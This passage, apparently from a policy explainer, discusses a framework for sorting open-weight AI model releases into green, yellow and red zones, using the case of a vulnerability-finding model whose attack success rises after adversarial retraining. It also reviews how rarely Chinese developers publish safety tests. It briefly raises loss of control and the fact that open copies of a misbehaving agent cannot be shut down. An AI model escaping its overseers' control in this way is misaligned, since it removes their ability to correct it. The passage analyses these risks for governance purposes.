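Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out of the risks they examine for open weights, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They say they will add this risk if the evidence changes. Their decision is debatable, because a provider can shut down a hosted agent that misbehaves, but not the copies of an open one.

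### One model in three zones

After assessing a model, the developer places it in a green, yellow or red zone. Suppose a company's model finds software flaws about as well as the best closed models but produces working attacks in only 1 of 100 tests. After the company's staff retrain it as an attacker would, it succeeds in 5. To release the weights, the company has to judge the result after retraining, whereas for a hosted version it could judge the original result with its filters in place.

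The model is too large to run on a laptop, so fewer people could retrain it. But anyone who can rent a server could run a copy that someone else has altered. Software makers have had only a few weeks to look for the flaws the model can find.

| Zone | What the company does | Effect on lawful users |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm | A hospital, a bank and a security team can all install the model |
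| Yellow | Restricts or stages the release, for example by starting with vetted researchers or offering an API | Approved security teams can begin repairs and start-ups can use the API, but the hospital that must keep its notes in-house has to wait |
| Red | Suspends or postpones the release until it has reassessed the model | Everyone who wanted the weights has to wait, including the security teams |

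Yellow seems right for this model. If software makers fixed most of the flaws over the next three months, the company could move the model to green without changing its weights. By the earlier estimate, the wait would cost the hospital about $650.

Resilience is the hardest factor to apply because it varies between organisations. A large bank may install a security fix within days, while a small clinic may take a year. The company releases the model to both at once, so it has to decide whose defences to base its assessment on.

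Tse and colleagues tell developers to weigh the added risk of an open release against its added benefit, but they give no number for how much risk a benefit such as a hospital's savings or a researcher's discovery would justify. They expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model, so two careful companies could put equivalent models in different zones.

The flexibility is still useful, because nobody has reliable figures for most of these risks. But a developer that wants to publish can always call its decision a matter of judgement. The decision would be easier to challenge if the developer had to state its estimates, as in the cost-benefit test described earlier.

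### What Chinese developers publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* summarises what it found:

| Published safety results | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A result for that specific model, at any time | 31 | 3.6% |
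| A result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |

SemiAnalysis accepted results on subjects from privacy to dangerous capabilities, but not general claims that a company had tested a model. It found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Concordia AI's outside assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, described at the start, covers all three.

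The 3.6% figure overstates the gap in some ways. Arab48 reports that the count included 116 research models and that SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's results to other sizes and versions of that model. A company that tested one model and released nine variants would get credit for one model in ten. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The 1.1% figure is more troubling for open weights because nobody can undo a release.

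CAICT, a state-linked research institute, evaluated 15 models from three companies in 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that CAICT's tests have found serious risks but that the institute reports most of the results anonymously. A hospital choosing between two Chinese models can't use anonymous results to compare them.

Incidents may be just as hard to learn about. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai also removed a public list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and says it will publish future findings through state databases.

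Z.ai helped write the November framework, which is a reason for both trust and caution. The company knows how open releases work in practice, and it endorsed a lower capability threshold for its own kind of product. But it benefits from lighter tests for models well behind the closed frontier, and the framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice. Tse and colleagues say worst-case tests with adversarial retraining are necessary before an open release. Z.ai reported none for GLM-5.3, which it released before the framework existed, and it is not obliged to report any for its next model.
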